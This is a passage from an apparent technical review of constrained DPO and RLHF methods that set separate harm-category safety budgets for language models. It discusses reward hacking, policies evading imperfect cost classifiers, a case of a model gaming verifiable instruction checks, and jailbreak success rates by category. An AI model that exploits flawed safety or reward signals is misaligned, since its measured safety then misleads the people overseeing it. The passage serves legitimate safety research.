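Ordinary DPO made the model more helpful and more harmful. C-DPO with λ = 0.4 met the budget and kept much of the gain in reward. Its advantage over Beaver-v1 may come partly from the starting model, since Beaver-v1 began as Alpaca-7B. The costs had a spread of 16.70 around an average of −0.58. If they were normally distributed, nearly half of the answers would still have a cost above zero, so compensation is as much of a problem here as in Safe RLHF.

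C-DPO extends easily to K categories because the combined score can become r − Σ_k λ_k · c_k. Classifiers can supply the costs, so C-DPO doesn't need comparisons within each category. But it brings back most of the work that DPO avoids. Developers need a reward model, a cost for every category and fresh answers to measure the average costs. They must also run DPO again each time they change the multipliers. The one-shot method avoids these repeated runs.

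### One stage of training for each goal

The formula for the best constrained policy also allows training in stages. Exponents add, so reweighting π_ref for reward and then reweighting the result for safety gives the same policy as doing both at once. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) use this fact in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, which introduces a method called SACPO. They first train a helpful policy π_r. They then run DPO on safety comparisons, with π_r as the new reference policy and β/λ as the new KL weight. If y_s is the safer answer in a pair and y_u the more harmful one, the loss in the second stage is

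−log σ( (β/λ) · [ log( π(y_s | x) / π_r(y_s | x) ) − log( π(y_u | x) / π_r(y_u | x) ) ] )

A larger multiplier means a smaller KL weight, which lets the safety data move the policy further from π_r.

SACPO outperformed Safe RLHF on helpfulness and harmlessness when applied to Alpaca-7B, with GPT-4 as the judge. Wachi and colleagues measured helpfulness on 129 benign prompts and harmlessness on 83 prompts written to provoke unsafe answers. They used separate sets because, in early trials on shared prompts, safe models received higher helpfulness ratings than the researchers thought they deserved.

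The team notes that the method extends to several safety functions, though it tested only one. With 14 harm categories, SACPO would need 15 training stages, each with its own multiplier. In theory the order of the stages makes no difference, and in the experiments it usually mattered little, but it produced a noticeable gap at β/λ = 0.01. Errors of this kind could build up over 15 stages, and a later stage could also undo some of an earlier stage's progress.

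Category labels are also hard to use with DPO, which needs comparisons between answers. SACPO can instead use Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable, so a privacy flag on each answer would be enough. But when Wachi and colleagues used KTO for the safety stage, the results were significantly worse than with DPO.

SACPO also requires developers to choose λ in advance. Wachi and colleagues advise against updating it during training, because repeated runs take a lot of compute and measurements of a language model's safety are noisy. Their practical variant, P-SACPO, trains one safety model with a deliberately large λ, then averages its weights with those of the helpful model. To try a new balance, the developer only has to average the weights again and test the merged model. This involves one mixing ratio for a single harm category,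 but 14 categories would require 14 ratios, and changing one could affect the harm rate in every other category.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* avoids choosing the multiplier λ in advance. Like SACPO, its method first trains a helpful model and then trains on safety comparisons. For a fixed multiplier, the second-stage loss equals SACPO's once the π_ref terms cancel, but the method repeats this stage while adjusting the multiplier. It trains two models, compared with three for Safe RLHF, and the paper reports better results than SACPO and results comparable to P-SACPO.

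Extending this method to several categories is harder than it looks. Suppose there are constraints on privacy and fraud. Solving the formula for the best policy for the privacy cost gives

c_privacy = (1/λ_privacy) · ( r − λ_fraud · c_fraud − β · log( π / π_ref ) ) + a constant for each prompt

Training on privacy comparisons therefore also requires the fraud cost. With 14 categories, the loss for each one would involve the other 13 costs, and developers would have to train more models to supply them. The formula also divides by the category's multiplier, which is zero whenever the policy would meet that category's budget without the constraint. A working version would have to drop such categories from training and bring them back if their harm rates rose.

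### Removing unsafe winners

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the simplest method, drops the multiplier and requires every answer to be safe, a strict rule that Dai and colleagues had abandoned. The best policy under this rule gives unsafe answers zero probability and reweights the safe ones by reward. It exists as long as π_ref gives safe answers at least some minimum probability on every prompt.

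SafeDPO approximates this policy by editing helpfulness comparisons, using one safe or unsafe label per answer:

- If the preferred answer is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap places.
- If both answers are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

It then runs DPO with a fixed margin Δ on the pairs that contain one safe and one unsafe answer. This requires training only one model, with no reward or cost model. Kim and colleagues used a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with about 27,000 training pairs and tested models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. They report nearly 100% safety but acknowledge that this strictness makes the models more conservative.

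They also prove that the size of the margin does not change the best policy. Under the strict rule, the ideal gap between a safe and an unsafe answer is already infinite, so adding three points to it makes no difference. *BSO* (2026), which proposes a rival method, describes the margin as a heuristic that does not follow from the training objective.

In practice the margin can matter, because training ends before the gap becomes infinite and because labels contain errors. Suppose π_ref is equally likely to give either answer, β = 1, and the labels are reversed in 10% of comparisons between them. Swapping alone then leaves a harm rate of 10%, and adding a margin of 3 lowers it to about 0.6%.

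Splitting SafeDPO's rule by category would not change its ideal policy either, because requiring an answer to be safe in all 14 categories is the same as requiring it to be safe overall. Separate limits matter only when developers tolerate some harm and want to control which categories it occurs in. Category labels could still change how training proceeds if the margin were larger for the categories in which the policy is furthest from meeting the safety requirement.

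Developers would have to decide how to handle pairs that involve two different harms. SafeDPO would drop the earlier pair of answers about the business partner's address and bank account. A version that applied the swapping rule to privacy alone would make the answer about the bank account the winner.

### A margin for each harm category

In *Cat-DPO*, Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) argue that a single safety score leaves models relatively unsafe in a minority of categories. Their method gives each category its own constraint with an adaptive margin, which tightens while the model still gives unsafe answers in that category and relaxes once the model catches up.

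The team compared Cat-DPO with six other preference-learning methods on two language models. According to the abstract, Cat-DPO improved overall helpfulness and harmlessness and reduced the variance in safety across categories and the gap between the safest and least safe categories. This is the most direct evidence so far that separate constraints can make a model's safety more even across kinds of harm. The abstract does not give the size of these improvements or mention over-refusal. Better average helpfulness makes blanket refusal unlikely, but the model could still refuse too many benign questions in the few categories with the largest margins.

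A smaller gap between categories is also different from meeting a budget in each. Consider an invented example with three equally common categories.

| | Violence | Fraud | Privacy | Average | Best-to-worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2% | 2% | 14% | 6% | 12 points |
| After | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0 points |

The average has improved and the gap has disappeared. But if every category had a budget of 3%, violence and fraud were within budget before the change, and no category is now. Equal rates may not be desirable either, since a developer would probably want a much stricter limit for child abuse than for insults.

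### When a margin works like a multiplier

Whether a category margin can enforce a budget depends on how the method treats pairs with a harmful winner. Suppose the developer leaves the helpfulness comparisons in their original order. Let h_k be 1 if an answer has the label for category k and 0 if it does not, and give each pair the margin

Σ_k Δ_k · ( h_k(y_l) − h_k(y_w) )

The margin is positive when the rejected answer is the harmful one and negative when the harmful answer won. With enough data, the gap in implied reward then settles at the true reward gap, minus Δ_k for each label on the first answer and plus Δ_k for each label on the second. The resulting policy is proportional to

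π_ref(y | x) · exp( ( r(x, y) − Σ_k Δ_k · h_k(x, y) ) / β )

This is the best policy for given multipliers, with Δ_k replacing λ_k and the label h_k as the cost. It also handles the address and bank account pair without dropping it, because its margin depends on the difference between the fraud and privacy margins.

If the developer swaps the pairs as SafeDPO does, the margin no longer has this meaning. The table shows the ideal policy's harm rate on the privacy prompts from the earlier two-category example, assuming the labels contain no errors. On these prompts, the harmful answer earns three more points of reward, and π_ref is equally likely to choose either answer.

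| Privacy margin | Pairs in original order | Unsafe winners swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 0% |
| 2 | 73.1% | 0% |
| 4.39 | 20% | 0% |
| 6 | 4.7% | 0% |

If the preference pairs keep their original order, the developer can reach a 20% budget by adjusting the margin, as Safe RLHF's dual update adjusts a multiplier. If the developer swaps the pairs, a 20% budget and a 1% budget lead to the same ideal policy, and the final harm rate depends on when training stops. A category might also need a large margin because it has few examples or unreliable labels, regardless of its effect on reward.

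Both versions need feedback on how the policy is doing in each category. A margin could use the average cost of fresh answers, as the multiplier in Safe RLHF does, but developers would then have to sample those answers during training and score them with a classifier for each category. That would bring back the problems with calibration and rare harms that affect learned multipliers.

The gaps between safe and unsafe answers in the training pairs can be a badly misleading measure of the policy's behavior, although checking them would take less compute because DPO already calculates them. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO to stop a small Brazilian-Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. In one of them, the model learned to rank its training pairs almost perfectly, but the answers it wrote freely did not change. An adaptive margin based on the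 training gaps would have relaxed while the model still needed correcting. The tests used only four to six questions each, so they show that this failure can happen but not how often.

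## Whether splitting the cost leaves fewer gaps to exploit

A cost model leaves an exploitable gap wherever it fails to detect a harmful answer. During training, the policy can drift towards such answers. After release, a user can search for them, or for the category of harm in which the policy is weakest. Separate budgets address weak categories more directly than errors in the costs.

### The policy in training and the user afterwards

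Training makes a policy more likely to give answers that score well, so the policy can come to evade the cost model without intending to. If the cost model misses some harmful answers, training still rewards those answers but doesn't penalize them, so they make up a growing share of the remaining harm.

Suppose a privacy classifier assigns a cost of 1 to 95% of a model's harmful answers and a cost of 0 to the other 5%, and all of them earn the same reward. At β = 1, a multiplier of 4 divides the probability of the detected answers relative to the missed ones by about 55. The missed answers therefore rise from 5% of the harmful ones before training to about 74% afterwards. Raising the multiplier further achieves little because it doesn't penalize the missed answers.

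A user who wants harmful help can target the weakest category, so a model with an even harm rate across categories is harder to exploit than an uneven one with the same average. In the earlier example, where the harm rate averaged 5% but was 13% on privacy prompts, someone who tries ten privacy requests has a 75% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, if the attempts are independent. If the rate were 5% in every category, the chance would be 40%.

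This second problem is the main reason to split the cost, because separate budgets stop low harm in one category from offsetting high harm in another. A large enough shared multiplier could also bring every category under its limit, but it would reduce reward more, as in the earlier example with violence and privacy prompts.

### Safety training that helps some categories and not others

Published tests show that safety is uneven in practice. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much computation an attacker needs to get harmful answers from a model. It compared Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with further reinforcement learning for safety. The attacks had up to ten tries at each of 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, and another language model judged the answers.

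The table shows the share of requests on which each attack succeeded. It also shows the average computation, in trillions of arithmetic operations, that each attack had used by the time it had succeeded on half the requests.

| Attack | Success, original | Success, safety-trained | Computation, original | Computation, safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| Intermediate | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
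| Most expensive | 36% | 67% | Never reached half | 189.0 |

Safety training helped against the first two attacks but made the third more effective. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the third attack relies on text unlike the adversarial prompts used in the safety training. That explanation doesn't involve harm categories, so a separate budget for each category might not have prevented the problem.

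The researchers then broke down the results by harm category for the attack that needed the least computation. Harassment and general harm were among the categories that improved most. In cybercrime and illegal activities, an attacker got more harmful answers per unit of computation from the safety-trained model than from the original. The paper is inconsistent about a third category that got worse. The main text lists chemical and biological harms, but a chart caption lists misinformation, which is among the biggest improvements in the main text.

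After safety training, reaching 50% success took about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime. This difference isn't visible in the overall success rate, which changed only from 86% to 83%. A separate cybercrime constraint could have exposed the weakness during training, provided the training prompts included enough cybercrime.

That condition may not have held. Ehghaghi and colleagues think uneven training data is the likely cause, citing earlier work in which some harm categories had more than three times as much coverage as others. They did not test this by changing the data. If they are right, collecting more cybercrime prompts might have helped even with a single cost.

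### A low average that hides a weak category

In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tested assistants of the kind that might run on smart glasses. They paired each of 2,902 harmful requests with a short first-person video and sorted the requests into six types of harm. When the models heard the requests and answered in text, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 was the safest of the nine tested, with an unsafe response rate of 15.9%, but it was disproportionately weak on psychological harm.

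Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the largest differences between harm categories. Its unsafe rate was 57.7% overall, but about 30% for physical harm and 75% for psychological harm. MiniCPM-o 4.5, an open model, had an unsafe rate of 77.3% overall, about 68% for physical harm and 86% for psychological harm. For most models, the rates were above average for privacy and psychological harm and below average for physical and financial harm.

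Some of this may be because the requests about psychological harm were subtler, so the researchers also asked each model what the user was trying to do and who might be hurt. Gemini 3 Flash answered these questions correctly for 86% of the privacy requests but only 58% of the psychological ones, although it tended to respond unsafely to both kinds of request.

A larger multiplier may be enough to change a model's behaviour when it recognises a privacy violation and helps anyway. But if the model does not recognise that a request could cause psychological harm, it must first learn to tell such requests from harmless ones, and a larger multiplier alone may make it refuse more of both. Gemini 3 Flash understood about 62% of the requests it answered unsafely, while each of the seven open models understood fewer than half.

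Both studies show that an overall safety rate can hide large differences between categories, which is the problem that separate budgets are supposed to solve. Neither tested a training method with category constraints, so they do not show that separate budgets solve it.

### When several costs share a blind spot

If an answer violates only privacy, only one of the 14 category costs, the one for privacy, is supposed to catch it. The other 13 add no protection against that answer unless they respond to harms outside their own categories.

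Separate cost models offer some redundancy when an answer involves more than one harm. If a fraud model and a privacy model each miss 10% of the answers that involve both harms, they will both miss 1% of those answers if their errors are independent, and 5.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Cost models that share a network or training data are likely to have correlated errors.

Research on reward models suggests that this is a serious limitation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed training several reward models for the same goal and combining their scores cautiously, for example by using the lowest. A later study, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested ensembles of four reward models. It used a larger model in place of human judgement to provide a "true" score for comparison with the learned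 one. The policies still overoptimised. The researchers argue that this happens because all four models can overrate the same unfamiliar answers.

The same study found that reward models were less accurate on unfamiliar answers. They ranked pairs of answers correctly 75.91% of the time when the answers used only words that were plausible continuations in the reward model's training data, but only 58.10% of the time, not far above chance, when the answers contained at least one implausible word. Answers with implausible words became more common as training went on. A policy that moves away from familiar harmful answers could likewise start producing answers that none of its category cost models scores reliably.

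Developers can reduce the shared errors by training some cost models on different base models or data. They can also discourage the policy from producing outputs unlike the training examples. The study's method does this by penalising implausible words, and the true score kept rising along with the learned one. The researchers used a single reward model and left testing with several to future work. For safety, the method would also need training examples of good answers to adversarial prompts, or it might penalise the refusals that developers want.

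### Limits on each part of a composite reward

Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) developed a constrained version of PPO that sets a limit for each of several reward models. They found that the components of a composite reward interact. A limit chosen for one score in isolation may therefore be wrong once training includes the others.

Category costs could interact in the same way. A privacy classifier might be accurate on the answers a model gives before it has a fraud constraint. Adding that constraint changes the answers, perhaps towards vaguer advice that the privacy classifier classifies badly. The same privacy budget would then correspond to a different rate of real harm.

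*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* re-tested the constrained method with one reward model. The constraint held the learned score near its target, but the true score kept changing. The researchers concluded that the learned score alone may not be enough to tell when overoptimisation begins, and that the multiplier made training less stable.

The re-test used only one reward model, so it could not examine interactions between components. It does show that keeping a learned score at its limit does not hold constant the quality that the score is meant to measure. Fourteen category costs could all meet their limits exactly while the actual rates of harm rose.

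### Harms that are not on the list

Separate costs cover only the harm categories that developers thought to include. In an earlier example, raising only the privacy multiplier moved most of the harm into fraud. A fraud multiplier would respond to that shift, but no multiplier would respond if fraud were missing from the list.

An experiment on instruction following shows how badly training can go when it rewards a model for passing checks that leave out something important. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, an existing dataset for rewarding a model when it meets requirements a program can verify, such as using a word a set number of times. None of the checks tests whether the answer does what the user asked for.

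By step 180 of training, the reward had reached its maximum of 1.0, and the median length of answers to held-out prompts had fallen from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390 it was 18 words. Some answers contained little except the required words, and later ones included empty section headings and long repetitions of a phrase. Scores on IFBench, a benchmark built around similar checks, rose from 27.0% to 43.0%. Scores on two broader tests of instruction following fell slightly, from 39.2% to 37.4% and from 32.4% to 31.6%.

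LIFT-Train, the researchers' own dataset, also includes checks that each section of a document has the right content. Neither training on it nor training on a version with prompts laid out like those in IFTrain caused the collapse. The topics still differed, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the content checks.

Safe RLHF would be unlikely to fail in exactly this way, because its reward model scores the whole answer for helpfulness. But rewarding helpfulness does not prevent harms outside the listed categories and may encourage them. A detailed answer that helps with a new kind of scam could earn a high reward and a cost near zero in every category.

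Like Goldstein and colleagues, developers could add a broader check. They might keep an overall harm cost alongside the category costs, or add a cost for harm that fits no category. An overall cost may have an advantage because annotators comparing two answers for general harmlessness can react to harms that have no label. But it would have to measure more than the sum of the category costs, or it would only count the same harms twice.

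Better coverage still depends on what annotators notice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) distinguishes a learned score that fails to match its labels from labels that fail to match what people intend, and it measures only the first problem. More of the same labels could make a fraud classifier agree with annotators more often, but they would not reveal a type of fraud that the annotators had marked as safe.

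### Fewer examples of each harm

Splitting a dataset by harm category leaves each cost model with fewer harmful examples to learn from, as few as perhaps 550 distinct answers for child abuse in BeaverTails. The total number of labels does not have to fall, since every answer in BeaverTails has a yes-or-no label for all 14 harm categories.

Small datasets make scores easier to exploit. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) attributes reward hacking partly to limited data, which can lead a reward model to overrate answers that people would dislike. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* cites earlier evidence that more training data and larger reward models reduce the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that strong optimisation can lead a model to systematically exploit small errors in a score.

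In the earlier privacy example, if scarce data raised the classifier's miss rate from 5% to 10% and the multiplier stayed at 4, the total relative probability of harmful answers after training would be about 1.7 times as high. A larger multiplier would hardly help, because most of the remaining harm would come from answers the classifier missed, which receive no penalty.

Sharing the lower layers of a network among categories partly offsets the scarcity of training data, but leads to more shared errors. Specialised classifiers may also be more accurate than a general one, as they were in the tests by Uehara and colleagues.

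Careful selection of examples may matter more than the size of the dataset. Pandit and colleagues trained the overall cost model for CS-RLHF on only 2,500 examples, and it helped to produce a much safer policy, but it still missed some unsafe answers. The classifier labeled 898 of 1,000 answers from the finished policy as safe, and human reviewers judged 56 of those unsafe. For a Safe RLHF policy, which had trained against a different cost model, it labeled 786 of 1,000 answers as safe, and 72 of those were unsafe.

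Fewer harmful answers got past the classifier after a policy was trained against it, but those answers may have been a larger share of the harmful answers that remained. Even if every answer it flagged was harmful, the classifier missed at least 35% of the harmful answers from the CS-RLHF policy, compared with at least 25% of those from the Safe RLHF policy. These are minimums, so they do not establish that the share rose. They are consistent with training removing the harm that a cost model can detect and leaving the rest. With a separate, smaller dataset for each of 14 harm categories, the same problem would arise in every category.

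### Weak spots inside a category

A privacy budget prevents fraud answers from compensating for privacy violations, but it still allows trade-offs between different kinds of privacy violation. A model could protect medical records well and home addresses badly, and still meet the budget. Replacing negative costs with zero would not prevent this, because a low rate of medical leaks could still offset a high rate of address leaks.

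Han and colleagues found variation of this kind when they sorted requests by who might be harmed. Muse Spark 1.2 responded unsafely to 10.6% of requests that could harm a person visible in the video, 17.7% of those that could harm the user, and 22.4% of those with no identifiable victim. The mix of harm types may differ between these groups, so some of the variation may be between harm categories rather than within them. Still, a developer who set budgets only by harm type could not directly control how the rate of unsafe responses varies with who might be harmed.

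The number of requests limits how finely harms can be split. Six types of harm and the study's four kinds of target make 24 combinations, so its 2,902 requests average 121 per combination. That is enough to find a large weakness but not to verify a 1% limit. Adding severity or language would multiply the number of combinations again.

A more practical approach is to reserve separate multipliers for harms that developers would refuse to trade off against each other, such as severe and minor privacy violations, and to test the remaining subgroups after training. If developers found that address leaks were common, they could collect more examples of them without adding a permanent constraint. This testing would catch failures only in the subgroups that someone thought to test, and a determined user can try others.

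### When a category's multiplier falls to zero

If harm in a category stays well within its budget, that category's multiplier falls to near zero. Training then stops reducing that harm, and further gains in helpfulness may raise it again.

If privacy harm is over its limit, raising a shared multiplier to reduce it also increases the penalty on violence and fraud. In the earlier two-category example, the shared multiplier that brought privacy harm down to 20% held violence harm at 3.3%. With separate multipliers, violence harm could rise to its full 20% budget, making the split version easier to exploit for a user seeking help with violence. Separate limits therefore improve the weakest category partly by allowing more harm in the strongest, unless developers set the budgets tightly.

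A model trained under little safety pressure may also have little margin against attacks. Suppose that with a multiplier of zero, a model gives a harmful answer 12% of the time, which is within a 20% budget. An attack that multiplied the odds of harm by 20 would raise the rate to 73%. With a multiplier of 3, the rate would start at 0.7%, and the same attack would raise it only to 12%. Real attacks may not multiply the odds so uniformly, but the example shows why meeting a budget on ordinary prompts can be poor evidence of robustness.

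There is indirect evidence that safety can erode when training turns to other goals. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested four successive versions of Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model. The attack that used the fewest resources succeeded on every request with the base model and on 50% after supervised fine-tuning. Success rose to 67% after preference training and to 90% after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. They suggest that the preference data had too few adversarial examples and that the final stage gave too little weight to appropriate refusals. None of these stages used category multipliers, so the results only illustrate the risk.

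A simple safeguard is to keep every multiplier above a small minimum. In the 12% example, a minimum of 1 would lower the harm rate to 4.8% before any attack. The model would become somewhat less helpful wherever the minimum was higher than the multiplier needed to meet the budget. Developers could instead tighten the budgets to allow for attacks, or include attacks in the prompts used to measure each category's cost, so that a newly discovered weakness raises the multiplier again.

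### Improving the single cost instead

CS-RLHF offers a competing explanation for uneven safety, that the original single cost model was poor. Pandit and colleagues replaced the cost model and the penalty but kept one overall measure of harm. They then tested the policy on JailbreakBench with 20 adversarial prompts in each of ten categories, and human evaluators counted the unsafe answers.

| Category | Safe RLHF failures (of 20) | CS-RLHF failures (of 20) |
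|---|---|---|
| Malware and hacking | 12 | 2 |
| Fraud and deception | 11 | 2 |
| Disinformation | 10 | 2 |
| Privacy | 10 | 2 |
| Sexual and adult content | 10 | 1 |
| Harassment and discrimination | 9 | 3 |
| Expert advice | 8 | 1 |
| Physical harm | 8 | 1 |
| Government decision-making | 6 | 1 |
| Economic harm | 2 | 2 |
| Total (of 200) | 86 | 17 |

With CS-RLHF, the overall failure rate fell from 43% to 8.5%, and the gap between the best and worst categories narrowed from 50 percentage points to 10. Cat-DPO also narrowed the gap, but it used a separate constraint for each category, which CS-RLHF did not. A better overall cost and a different penalty prevented most of the malware and privacy failures, though a developer who saw only the Safe RLHF column might have concluded that those categories needed their own budgets.

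The data show a large overall improvement, which reached nine of the ten categories, but 20 prompts per category are too few to show that the remaining risk is evenly spread. Two failures in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Apart from economic harm, even the differences between the Safe RLHF categories are about as large as chance alone would produce.

The share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 47.0% to 85.5%, so the improvement did not come from refusing everything. On XSTest, human evaluators found that the CS-RLHF policy responded appropriately to 225 of the 250 harmless prompts, compared with 221 for Safe RLHF.

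Each change alone raised the share of safe answers on JailbreakBench, from 57.0% to 67.5% with the new penalty and to 71.0% with the new cost model. With both, the share reached 91.5%. This gain of 34.5 points is ten points more than the sum of the two separate gains, which suggests that a strong penalty is most useful when the cost is accurate. Pandit and colleagues did not break down the results for each change alone by category, so it is unclear which one helped more with malware or privacy.

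How much the limit itself contributed is also uncertain. The paper lists thresholds of −0.4 and −0.5, although its costs range from 0 to 1. If those thresholds are taken literally, no policy could meet them, so the penalty would apply throughout training with a fixed weight of 20. If the sign follows the convention in the original Safe RLHF paper, the limit is an average cost of 0.4 or 0.5, which would be very loose. The benchmark may also favour CS-RLHF somewhat, since the team wrote 200 of the prompts in its own dataset in a style similar to the benchmark's.

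None of the training experiments described so far compares one cost with many while keeping everything else the same. The Cat-DPO experiments compare it with different preference-learning methods, and CS-RLHF does not split its cost. A fair comparison could use the same category classifiers for both versions. One policy would train on the sum of the classifiers' costs with a single multiplier, and the other would have a multiplier for each category. Both would start from the same model and train on the same prompts for the same amount of time, and the researchers would adjust the budgets until both policies were equally helpful.

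Researchers could then compare the harm rate in each version's worst category, both under ordinary prompts and under attack. Leaving one category out of the costs in both versions would also show whether splitting pushes harm into areas that no cost measures. The test would need far more prompts than JailbreakBench has. Detecting a fall in one category's harm rate from 10% to 5%, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, would take about 430 prompts per policy in that category, or about 6,000 per policy across 14 categories.
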